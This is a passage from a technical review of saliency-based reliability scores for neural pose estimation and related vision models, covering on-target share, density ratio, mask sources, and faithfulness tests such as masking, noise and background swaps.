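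The pointing game counts a hit if the most salient pixel lies on the target. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it to compare saliency methods by their hit rates over thousands of images. For a single prediction the score is either 0 or 1, so a filter has no threshold to adjust. Large or central objects are also easy to hit. On Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, while gradients scored 76.0% to 79.3%, depending on the network. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and other kinds of object in view, the centre scored 42.6% and gradients scored 56.8% to 61.4%.

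In a coarse map, many pixels can tie for the maximum. The Quantus software library counts a hit if any tied pixel lies on the target. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that drawing one tied pixel at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that give every pixel in a region the same value.

The density ratio compares the average saliency per pixel inside the mask with the average outside:

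$$D=\frac{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}s_i}{\frac{1}{N-|M|}\sum_{i\notin M}s_i}$$

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses the inverse ratio, outside over inside, to measure how much image classifiers rely on context. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) subtracts the outside average from the inside average, and sorts images by the result to find those in which a classifier responds to the background. When all the saliency in a map doubles, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same, so the difference can only compare images whose maps have the same scale.

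### The effect of target size

Suppose a distant robot covers 10% of the image and gets 40% of the saliency, while a nearby robot covers 60% and gets 70%.

| | Distant robot | Nearby robot |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the mask, $a$ | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| On-target share, $p$ | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Share divided by area, $p/a$ | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| Density ratio, $D$ | 6.0 | 1.56 |

The share ranks the nearby robot's estimate as more reliable, and the density ratio ranks the distant robot's estimate as more reliable. A filter that requires a share of at least 0.5 rejects the distant robot, while one that requires a density ratio of at least 3 rejects the nearby one. The scores disagree because the density ratio corrects for area:

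$$D=\frac{p/(1-p)}{a/(1-a)}$$

A perfectly even map has a share equal to $a$, so if a robot fills 60% of the image, a share of 0.70 is only 0.10 higher than an even map's. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured this effect while comparing versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. On Pascal VOC, the best version put an average of 0.539 of its positive saliency inside the object's box. An even map would score only 0.322 there, but on ImageNet, where the objects fill more of the picture, it would score 0.547, which is higher than the best version's score on Pascal VOC.

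Kohlbrenner and colleagues also report $p/a$, which can change the order of the methods. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, had a higher share than one version of relevance propagation (0.710 against 0.693) but a lower $p/a$ (1.640 against 1.797).

The same effect sets the chance level of the pointing game. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) tests heatmaps from a system that anticipates road collisions. The annotated boxes around the danger cover 11.5% of the image on average, so a random point would land in one 11.5% of the time.

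Dividing by the area creates the opposite bias. The value of $p/a$ cannot exceed $1/a$, so the nearby robot could score at most 1.67 even if it had all the saliency, while the distant robot scores 4.0 with less than half. The density ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes unstable when almost all the saliency lies inside the mask, because its denominator approaches zero.

Neither score is neutral about size even when the network responds to both robots in the same way. Suppose that in each image half of the saliency belongs to the robot and the other half is speckle, spread evenly over the whole image. The shares are then 0.55 for the distant robot and 0.80 for the nearby one, and the density ratios are 11 and 2.7. One can correct for the speckle by subtracting the share that an even map would have:

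$$p'=\frac{p-a}{1-a}$$

This gives 0.5 for both robots. For the two robots in the table it gives 0.33 and 0.25, a much smaller difference than with either of the other scores. The correction is exact only if the stray saliency is spread evenly, and on a real wall it may be concentrated around posters and door frames.

A filter may not need to correct for a robot's size in the image, because distant robots look smaller and their estimates also tend to be worse. But a filter could reject distant robots by the area of the mask alone, without a backward pass, so a test of a saliency score should compare it with mask area.

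### Where the target mask comes from

Arras and colleagues used artificial scenes, so they could make exact masks by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own colour. A robot in a gym can't re-render its surroundings, so it needs another source of masks.

A detector's box takes little extra computation, because many pose systems already locate the object before estimating its pose. However, the box also contains background. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off. For thin objects, the amount of background depends on the rotation, which is part of what the network is estimating. A rod 20 cm long and 1 cm wide fills its box when it stands upright in the image. It fills only 9% of the box when tilted by 45°, and saliency on the background in the rest of the box counts as on-target.

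A segmentation model marks the target pixel by pixel. It needs no poses, although its training usually requires outlines drawn by people or rendered by software. Its mistakes affect the score even when the pose is right. If it misses half of the robot, the saliency on that half counts as background. Blur and darkness can also make both the segmentation model and the pose network fail, and a filter may then reject bad estimates only because the mask is poor.

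If the user has a 3D model of the object, a third option is to place the model at the predicted pose, project it through the camera and use the pixels it covers as the mask. This requires no second network, but it is circular because a wrong pose gives a wrong mask.

The circularity sometimes helps. If the network responds to the robot but places it a metre too far to the left, the mask lands on the wall and the share of saliency inside it drops. The filter then rejects a bad estimate, even though the network used the right pixels. In this case, the score reflects a mismatch between the predicted pose and the image, which render-and-compare methods check more directly.

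Other errors raise the share. The distant robot in the table has 40% of the saliency on 10% of the image. Suppose the other 60% is spread evenly over the background. If the network estimates half the true distance, the rendered robot is about twice as wide and twice as tall, so the mask covers 40% of the image. If this mask contains the real robot, it also covers a third of the background and therefore a third of the background's saliency. The share rises from 0.40 to 0.60 because the estimate is wrong. The density ratio falls from 6 to 2.25, so it would be the better warning in this case.

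The score fails worst when the network mistakes a poster for the robot. The saliency and the rendered mask both fall on the poster, so the share of saliency inside the mask is close to 1 even though the prediction is wrong. A detector's box can fail in the same way if it comes from the pose network, as in EfficientPose. A separate segmentation model would avoid this unless it made the same mistake.

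### Margins and partly hidden targets

Even an exact mask can exclude some of the target's saliency. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, a network that recognised sheep had a large part of its saliency on the animal's border. An edge is a contrast between the pixels on its two sides, so some of the border's saliency can fall just outside the mask, and coarse maps spread it further.

Enlarging the mask reduces this problem. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* adds a margin of 15 pixels so that maps only 7 cells across can be compared fairly with finer ones. But a fixed margin favours small targets, because it multiplies the area of a square target 20 pixels wide by 6.25 and that of a target 200 pixels wide by only 1.32. A margin proportional to the target's width would multiply both areas by the same factor. The area $a$ in the formulas must be that of the enlarged mask, whatever the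 margin.

The score can also depend on distance. Kibria and Lafond compare the saliency maps of bird classifiers with maps of annotated parts such as the beak and wings. They use the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. Saliency at the far side of the image therefore increases this distance much more than saliency just outside the bird. For pose estimation, the reference map could come from the target mask, though errors in the mask would carry over to the score.

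When the target is partly hidden, the share depends on whether the mask includes the hidden part. A segmentation model usually marks only the visible part, but a 3D model rendered on its own also covers the hidden part. Suppose a bag hides half of the robot, and 30% of the saliency lies on the visible half and 10% on the bag in front of the other half. The share is 0.30 with a mask of the visible pixels and 0.40 with the rendered mask, which counts that part of the bag as robot. A depth camera could correct the rendered mask by detecting objects in front of the robot. The correct mask is smaller, though, so a partly hidden robot will tend to have a lower share for the same reason that a distant one does.

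### STAR

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the on-target share to test whether a method, also called STAR, makes a robot's actions depend more on the object in the task. The method applies to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It changes how the last third of a trained model's layers combine their updates, without retraining the model.

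The model outputs a short sequence of actions. They average these into one vector $u$ and define the scalar

$$g=u^{\top}\operatorname{sg}\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that the backward pass treats the bracket as fixed. The saliency of a pixel is the magnitude of the derivative of $g$, combined over the colour channels. Their "target-object gradient score" is the share of this saliency that lies on the task object.

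Fixing the bracket makes little difference, because a unit vector can only change at right angles to itself. The derivative of $g$ is therefore the same as that of the norm $\lVert u\rVert$, up to a factor that cancels in the share. This gives the score the same defect as the norm of a pose, in that a pixel that changes only the direction of the average action gets no saliency. The defect matters for a robot arm, because an object's position often determines which way the arm should move. Averaging the actions also lets a pixel's effects on early and late actions cancel.

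They tested a model called $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks with five splits, each of which changes something different. The mean gradient score was higher with STAR on all five splits, and most differences between paired samples were positive. The success rates were less consistent:

| Split | What changes | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
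| Language | Wording of the instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Object | Colour, texture or size of objects | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Swap | Starting positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Task | Target object, action or goal | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Environment | Background, lighting or textures | 65.8% | 65.0% |

STAR ran 500 episodes on each split, so a change of 2 percentage points is only ten episodes, and the three drops may be due to chance. A higher share of saliency on the object went with a clear gain in success on only one of the five splits, the task split, where success rose by 12 percentage points.

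The type of map also mattered, because the share of attention on the task object hardly changed and attention maps would have missed the effect that gradients showed. A separate test without gradients supported the gradient result. Zhao and colleagues replaced the object's pixels with the image's mean colour and measured the relative change in a late layer's internal state. The change was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it. To control for size, they also masked equally large areas elsewhere. Masking the object had 1.8 times the effect of the stronger control when STAR was not used, and 2.0 times when it was.

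All of these results compare averages between two ways of running a model, so they don't show which single predictions are reliable. Using the share as a filter would require evidence that, when the model always runs the same way, actions with a higher share succeed more often. Zhao and colleagues do not test this.

### Shape scores

Some scores avoid the problem of finding a mask by using only the shape or size of the saliency map. Let $q_i=s_i/\sum_j s_j$ be the fraction of the saliency at pixel $i$, $v_i$ the pixel's position in the image, and $c=\sum_i q_iv_i$ the map's centre of mass. Three common quantities are

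$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,\qquad V=\sum_i q_i\lVert v_i-c\rVert^2,\qquad T=\sum_i s_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when a single pixel has all the saliency and $\log N$ when the saliency is spread evenly over all $N$ pixels. The spread $V$ is the average squared distance of the saliency from its centre of mass. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* describes a similar measure, called concentration, within an annotated box. $T$ is the total magnitude of the saliency. The usual guess is that concentrated maps and small gradients go with good predictions, so a reliability score would be the negative of $H$, $V$ or $T$.

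Entropy does not depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a map that marks the robot neatly would give random speckle with the same entropy. The spread distinguishes these two maps, but it penalises objects whose informative parts lie far apart, such as the two ends of a dumbbell. Entropy and spread both tend to be larger for a nearby target, because it covers more pixels. Neither can distinguish a compact patch of saliency on the robot from an equally compact one on a poster.

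The magnitude of an input gradient has a more direct meaning. If camera noise changes each pixel independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s_i$ combines all the outputs by their L2 norm, the estimate moves by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This is the root-mean-square change for small noise. Large gradients therefore predict an unsteady estimate, but a steady estimate can still be wrong. For example, a network that predicted the same average pose for every image would have no saliency at all, so it would get a perfect reliability score if the score were based on magnitude.

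Gradient magnitude also depends on distance. An object of width $w$ at distance $z$ appears $fw/z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If a network estimates distance from apparent width, a one-pixel error in that width shifts the estimate by about $z^2/(fw)$. For a focal length of 600 pixels and a robot 20 cm wide, the shift is 0.8 cm at 1 metre and 13 cm at 4 metres. A filter that rejects large gradients may therefore reject distant robots, as filtering by on-target share does.

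### Stability scores

A map that changes a lot when the image barely changes may be a sign of trouble. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a stability score called the Explanation Reliability Index. If $E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $\tau$ is a random small change and $d$ measures the difference between two maps, the average drift and the score are

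$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d\big(E(x),E(\tau(x))\big)\big],\qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

A drift of 0 gives a score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. Converting drift to a score does not change the order of the predictions, so a filter could use the drift directly. In the simplest version, $\tau$ adds a little noise to the image. Other versions compare maps from successive training checkpoints or adjacent time steps. Comparing time steps would suit a robot that already computes a map for every frame, whereas adding noise requires a new map for each noisy copy. When the change moves the target in the image, the maps have to be aligned first, or the score will penalise saliency that correctly follows the target.

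Despite its name, the index measures the reliability of the explanation, not the accuracy of the prediction. A network that always infers the pose from a marker board could have very stable maps even when its estimates are wrong. The input gradient can also vary between nearly identical images while the estimate stays the same. Sengupta and colleagues found that gradient methods were often unstable and that measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, were more stable. But mutual information describes how features and outputs relate across a whole dataset and gives no separate map for each input, so it can be useless for deciding which estimate to reject, even if it is stable.

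### Learned scores

One can also train a model on saliency maps instead of choosing a formula. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) does this for self-driving cars, based on the idea that unusual maps accompany unexpected conditions. ThirdEye can score a map by its average pixel value or with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it (*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024). An autoencoder trained on maps of normal driving should reconstruct similar maps well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $\hat S$ is the reconstruction of the map $S$, the reliability score can be $-\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2$.

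Scoring a map by how unusual it is requires no labels, only a collection of maps from normal operation. But in a new gym, most maps may look unusual even when the estimates are good. The map can also look ordinary when the estimate is wrong, if the network regularly makes the same mistake in the laboratory, such as confusing the robot with its mirror image.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) train a second network to predict the main network's error. The main network estimates the steering angle from a camera image. The second network has the same architecture, but it takes the saliency map as input and learns to predict the difference between the estimated angle and the recorded one. An accurate network makes too few mistakes to learn from, so they use a weakly trained version of the main network to produce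 the training maps. The second network therefore learns from the errors of a worse model, which may differ from those of the model it will monitor.

For pose estimation, a simpler version would train a linear classifier on a few numbers, such as the on-target share, the area of the mask, the entropy and the total magnitude. Jammalamadaka and colleagues did something similar with 59 features. The classifier could learn from examples how much a low share matters for a small target, so the user would not have to choose a size correction. However, it would need a calibration set with known poses.

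## Does saliency on the background show that the network relies on it?

A low on-target share is a useful warning only if saliency on the background means that the network relies on the background. This depends on the saliency map's faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what changes the network's output. The obvious test is to change the background and see what happens to the estimate, as Govi and colleagues did for object pose in 2023.

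### The Linemod marker study

They tested EfficientPose, which was highly accurate on Linemod and takes the whole image as input rather than a crop around the object. Besides the printed markers, Linemod images contain other objects that keep the same position relative to the target, so a network could also infer the pose from these.

Govi and colleagues hid the markers by painting a black square over them. They located the four corners of the marker board once for each object, as 3D points relative to the object, and then projected them onto each image using the object's true pose. For each of three objects (an ape figurine, a can and a bottle of glue), they trained one model on the original images and one on the masked images, and tested both models on both versions. The table gives the fraction of correct estimates under the 10% rule, using ADD for the ape and the can and the more lenient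 ADD-S for the glue.

| Object | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on masked | Trained on masked, tested on masked | Trained on masked, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.877 | 0.016 | 0.885 | 0.000 |
| Can | 0.985 | 0.032 | 0.992 | 0.167 |
| Glue | 1.000 | 0.303 | 1.000 | 0.408 |

Every model was accurate on the kind of image it had trained on and far worse on the other kind.

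The saliency maps of the models trained on the originals seemed to explain why. For the ape, the input gradient of the classification output was concentrated on the figurine, while the gradient of the rotation output was more scattered and also covered the markers. This would be expected if the network recognised the ape by its appearance but estimated its rotation partly from the board. With the regression form of Grad-CAM, the saliency for the ape lay on both the figurine and the markers. For the can, it covered a large area that included the can and other objects, and for the bottle, it lay on the markers rather than the bottle. Govi and colleagues judged all these maps only by eye.

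On masked images, the maps of these models were sometimes blank. Govi and colleagues attribute this to the black pixels, whose value is zero. But a pixel with a value of zero can still have a large gradient, since the derivative of $wx$ is $w$ even at $x=0$. The cause therefore remains unclear. Blank maps would be a problem for a filter, because the on-target share is 0/0 when the total saliency is zero, and they occurred on the kind of image where most estimates failed.

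### Lost cues and unfamiliar input

The two versions of each image differ only in the background, so the collapse proves that the estimates depend on background pixels, but not that the network had read the pose from the markers. A network that used only the ape might also fail if a large black shape absent from its training data disrupted its internal features.

The reverse test shows that this alternative is serious. The models trained on masked images had never seen the markers, so they could not have learned to rely on them, yet their performance collapsed when the markers appeared. A collapse after covering part of an image is therefore not enough to show that the model relied on the covered part.

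However, these models may also have lost a cue. Govi and colleagues placed the black square using the true pose, so its four corners reveal the pose just as the markers do. They suspected that the glue model had learned to use the edges of the square, which are less distinct in the original images. If so, the mask replaced one background cue with a simpler one. EfficientPose also sometimes failed to detect the ape on masked images, so part of the drop in accuracy came from detection rather than from the rotation output that the maps explain.

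The maps were also a poor guide to which estimates failed. For the ape model trained on masked images, the saliency lay on other objects in the background and hardly changed between the two versions of the images, although accuracy fell from 0.885 to zero. The can model's maps also looked the same in both tests, although its accuracy fell from 0.992 to 0.167. A reliability score computed from these maps would probably have been similar for accurate and failed estimates.

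Researchers already knew that Linemod's backgrounds could be a problem. *Real-Time Seamless Single Shot 6D Object Pose Prediction* (2017) describes a network trained on Linemod objects pasted onto random images, because the real backgrounds are similar in the training and test sets. This training removes the background as a useful cue and also gets the network used to unfamiliar surroundings. It is a good remedy, but because it does both, it can't show whether the collapse came from losing the cue or from the unfamiliar surroundings.

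### What a gradient can miss

Some errors in reading a saliency map come from the gradient itself. It measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes. Suppose a network's output is

$$y=2x_T+3x_B$$

where $x_T$ is the brightness of a target pixel and $x_B$ that of a background pixel. If $x_T=0.9$ and the background pixel is black, so that $x_B=0$, the whole output of 1.8 comes from the target. But the saliencies are 2 and 3, so the on-target share is only 0.4. The map correctly shows that brightening the background pixel would change the output. It doesn't show that the background produced this estimate.

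Saliency can also be low on a background that the network relies on, if the background contains several copies of the same cue. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the visibility of two markers, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the network's output depends on them through $\min(1,m_1+m_2)$. When both markers are fully visible, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A tiny change to either marker has no effect, so both have zero saliency. Covering one marker has no effect either, but covering both reduces the output to 0. A board full of markers is redundant in this way, so a network could depend completely on the board while the saliency map showed little there.

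Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that saliency can also be strong on regions the network doesn't rely on when an object's position varies between images. They built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a fixed, uninformative pattern. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and setting the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, yet the input gradients were strong on both blocks.

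When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image and trained new networks, the gradients marked only the digit. They concluded that gradients can "leak" to places where the informative feature appears in other images. They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the informative block can be in any of five positions, an ideal classifier exists whose gradient is equally large at all five, so only a fifth of the saliency falls on the informative block in a given image. A robot can appear almost anywhere in a camera image, so a pose network might show saliency on an empty stretch of wall because robots stood there in the training images, and a filter would then reject a good estimate.

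The leak disappeared after adversarial training, which exposes a network to small input changes chosen to cause errors. Shah and colleagues also tested real photographs by training new networks on only the most salient or only the least salient pixels. When saliency came from ordinary networks, the least salient pixels supported better classification than the most salient on two standard datasets if less than 40% of the pixels were kept. When it came from adversarially trained networks, the most salient pixels were generally more informative. Whether background saliency is meaningful can therefore depend on the network's training, even when the saliency method is the same.

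### Randomising the network

A faithful map should at least change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, either cumulatively from the output back towards the input or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network had learned nothing about how images relate to their classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

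Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized. An on-target share computed from such a map would depend mostly on the image. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. An edge detector can mark an object neatly, so a plausible map is not evidence that the method is faithful to the network.

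The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after many layers of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison kept the signs of the values, but stayed high when it used absolute values. This happens because integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the shapes in the image survive even if the gradient is random. This matters for reliability scores because the on-target share uses absolute values, and so discards the signs, which responded most clearly to the change in the network.

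Later work showed that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, a shape and a digit, only one of which determines the label. A network trained to identify the shape should then have a different map from one trained to identify the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version. Failures in the original tests may therefore be partly due to images with a single object, where a map could mark nothing else. For pose estimation, a similar check would use images with several objects and compare the trained network with one trained on shuffled poses. A saliency method can pass this check and still give the background too much or too little saliency.

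### Known and unknown shortcuts

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, nobody knew which pixels the networks used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on images with known shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a small text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the cue. They classed a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

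They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. These are the results for input gradients on images with the tag:

| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

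When the network ignored the tag, the maps still marked it almost as strongly as when the network relied on it, and even more strongly for the dogs. Saliency on the tag therefore could not show whether a network relied on it. The tag's sharp edges may attract saliency even if the network doesn't use them, and posters and door frames in a gym could have the same effect. For the blurred background, however, none of the methods reliably revealed the networks that depended on it.

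In the 2022 study, 200 people also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the networks that relied on them, whichever explanation method they saw. Among participants who did know, those who saw saliency maps gave a median rating of 3. Only one method led this group to reject the networks, with a median rating of 2, and it tests for a concept that the user has to name in advance.

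Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged these conclusions in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their test of the similarity index, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 and a perfect map scored 1.000, so the index can hide large differences in quality. They instead trained a classifier to tell whether a single map came from a reliant network. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, using 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 to test it.

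With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time on the other (guessing would give 50%). On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing suspicious. Saliency maps can therefore contain information about reliance that has little to do with how much saliency lies on the cue. This result gives some support to scores learned from maps, but less to the on-target share. Training such a classifier also requires many networks whose reliance is already known, while a robot's owner usually has one network and doesn't know its shortcuts.

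A saliency map cannot mark a shortcut that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training images so that a classifier learned to rely on it instead of the animal. When the classifier got a test image without the patch wrong, Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not there to highlight. Similarly, if a pose network had learned to rely on printed markers, its estimates might fail in a gym without any, and no saliency map of the gym could show that the missing markers were the cause.

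### Deleting pixels and adding noise

A test that deletes pixels in order of saliency, starting with the most salient, needs a random order as a control, because removing enough pixels changes any output. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports such a test on 200 images of hand signs, replacing the removed pixels with blurred ones. The average probability of the predicted sign along the deletion curve was 0.081 when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 when they were removed at random. When pixels were added back to a blurred image, the average was 0.888 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 in random order. Grad-CAM therefore found pixels that mattered to the prediction, at least on average.

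The pixels used to replace the removed ones can distort the result, as the black squares did on Linemod. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that a fixed fill value can confound these tests, and that the outcome also depends on the number of pixels removed at a time. Filling the gaps with plausible image content reduces the problem. For pose networks, the outline of the gap can also distort the result, because a hole shaped like the robot still shows where the robot was and roughly which way it faced.

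Deletion is cleaner in vision transformers, because one can drop a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removes one token at a time to measure how much a network depends on parts of the image that should be irrelevant. This dependence varied substantially with training, even among networks with the same architecture. But removing one token at a time misses redundant cues, as does covering one of the two markers in the example above.

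Maps may be faithful in one setting but not in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tests attention maps in networks that detect fake speech. The researchers changed the input and checked whether the parts with more attention had more effect. The correlation between attention and effect was 0.62 for recordings replayed through a loudspeaker. For computer-generated speech it was −0.28, which was not distinguishable from zero. The maps were numerically stable in both cases, so stability scores can't replace a test of faithfulness. Sengupta and colleagues do not present their stability score as a replacement.

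Noise offers a way to measure reliance without deleting anything. The image keeps its content, and the experimenter adds random noise only to the object or only to the background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* applies this to about 5,000 test images with hand-drawn object outlines, at seven noise levels. If $a_T$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_B$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

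$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_B-a_T}{2\min(\bar a,1-\bar a)}$$

The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the network depends more on the object. For example, accuracies of 0.6 with noise on the object and 0.8 with noise on the background give 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so values are comparable between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the size of each region gave similar results.

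The networks differed greatly in this sensitivity, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects by similar amounts on average. Ranking the networks by saliency would have missed most of the differences in how much they relied on the background. Adversarially trained networks of one common type depended on the background more than ordinary ones did, although Shah and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes gradients cleaner. A clean map therefore doesn't imply that a network ignores the background. The maps did help find particular shortcuts, such as water behind ships and twigs around birds.

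*Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, rewarding it when its saliency map matched the relevant region. Compared with the original model, the new one lost more accuracy from noise in the foreground and less from noise in the background. This is what we would expect if saliency reflected reliance, but it compares two models and doesn't show that the map is right for any single answer.

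A noise test suits pose networks because it can work without labels. One can add noise to either the target or the background and measure how far the estimated pose moves in each case, rather than how accurate it is. This requires a target mask and several forward passes, but no gradients.

### Swapping the background

Replacing the background is a larger change than adding noise. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the backgrounds of object photographs with plain grey. Most classifiers got worse, but the best ones improved. A grey background is unfamiliar to all of them, so unfamiliarity does not always cause accuracy to collapse. When the researchers rotated the background while keeping the object upright, the best classifiers were unaffected and the weaker ones lost some accuracy. Rotation preserves most of the background's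 colours and textures, so the new image is less strange than one with a grey background.

For pose estimation, one can cut out the target, paste it at the same place in other backgrounds and compare the estimates. The target's pose relative to the camera hasn't changed, so the estimate should stay the same. Any change measures the background's effect, and no label is needed. Pasting can leave visible edges, so a fair comparison would also paste the target into a second photograph of the same scene. If the second photograph changes the estimate as much as a different room does, the edges are probably the cause.

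Such a swap could also resolve the ambiguity in the Linemod study. One could paste the ape from one image onto the marker board from another, where the board has a different orientation. If the network infers the pose from the markers, its estimate should move towards the pose that matches the second board. If it uses the ape and the unfamiliar combination merely disrupts it, its errors should not be biased towards that pose. Govi and colleagues did not run this test, though Linemod contains the necessary images.

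### Masks with controls of equal size

A control can also show whether a mask's location matters, or only its size. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in its tests of SeeR-VLA, a vision-language-action model like the one in the STAR study. Besides the colour image, the model receives a "pointmap", which stores the 3D position of the surface visible at each pixel, relative to the robot's gripper.

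They computed the gradient of the predicted gripper movement with respect to these positions. In their examples, the saliency was concentrated on the object that the robot had to pick up. To test whether the model really used these positions, they masked parts of the pointmap in eight simulated pick-and-place tasks and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| Mask on the pointmap | Success |
|---|---|
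| None | 52.9% |
| Target object and robot | 42.1% |
| Same shape, moved to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| Same number of pixels, scattered at random | 52.5% |

The shifted mask is the more important control because it has the same shape as the real one. Masking the object and the robot caused a drop of 10.8 percentage points, while the two controls caused drops of 1.4 and 0.4. If each condition used 400 episodes (50 per task, as in one run of the main experiments), the standard error of a difference would be about 3.5 points. The 10.8-point drop would then be well outside the range expected by chance, unlike the other two.

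This design avoids much of the trouble with the black squares. Lee and colleagues filled the gaps with the special value that the model uses for missing depth readings, so the mask differed less from the model's usual input than a painted shape would. Such gaps may have been rare in the simulator, though. The controls show directly that a gap of the same size does little harm elsewhere.

The mask removed the object and the robot together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also left the colour image untouched, which may be why the robot still succeeded in 42.1% of the attempts. Saliency on the colour image was spread more widely over the scene, and no masking experiment tested whether the model relied on background colours. As in the STAR study, the agreement between saliency and intervention is an average over episodes, not a result for single predictions.

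### Reconstructing the cues of a spacecraft network

One can also look for the cues that are enough to produce the right pose, instead of removing cues from an image. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) does this for SPNv2, a network that estimates a satellite's pose from a single image. It uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), which stores a 3D scene as the colour and density at each point and can render it from any viewpoint.

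The NeRF renders the scene at a chosen pose, and SPNv2 estimates the pose from the rendered image. The loss measures the difference between the two poses, and its gradient passes back through SPNv2 to the NeRF. SPNv2's weights stay fixed, so only the scene changes. After 1,000 updates, each based on ten images, the scene contains whatever SPNv2 needs to recover the pose from different directions. A saliency map, by contrast, explains one image at a time.

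The resulting scene consisted mainly of the satellite's structural edges and features that break its symmetry, such as antennas, sun sensors and a rod used for steering. SPNv2 was about as accurate on these renderings as on its usual synthetic images, so these cues were enough for that accuracy.

SPNv2 predicts the pose directly and also marks keypoints in heatmaps. The cues depended on which output Legrand and colleagues used for the loss. When they used the direct pose, two thin antennas on the sides appeared. These antennas are useful for determining the satellite's rotation because they are asymmetrical and far from its centre. The scene was mostly edges when the loss used the heatmaps.

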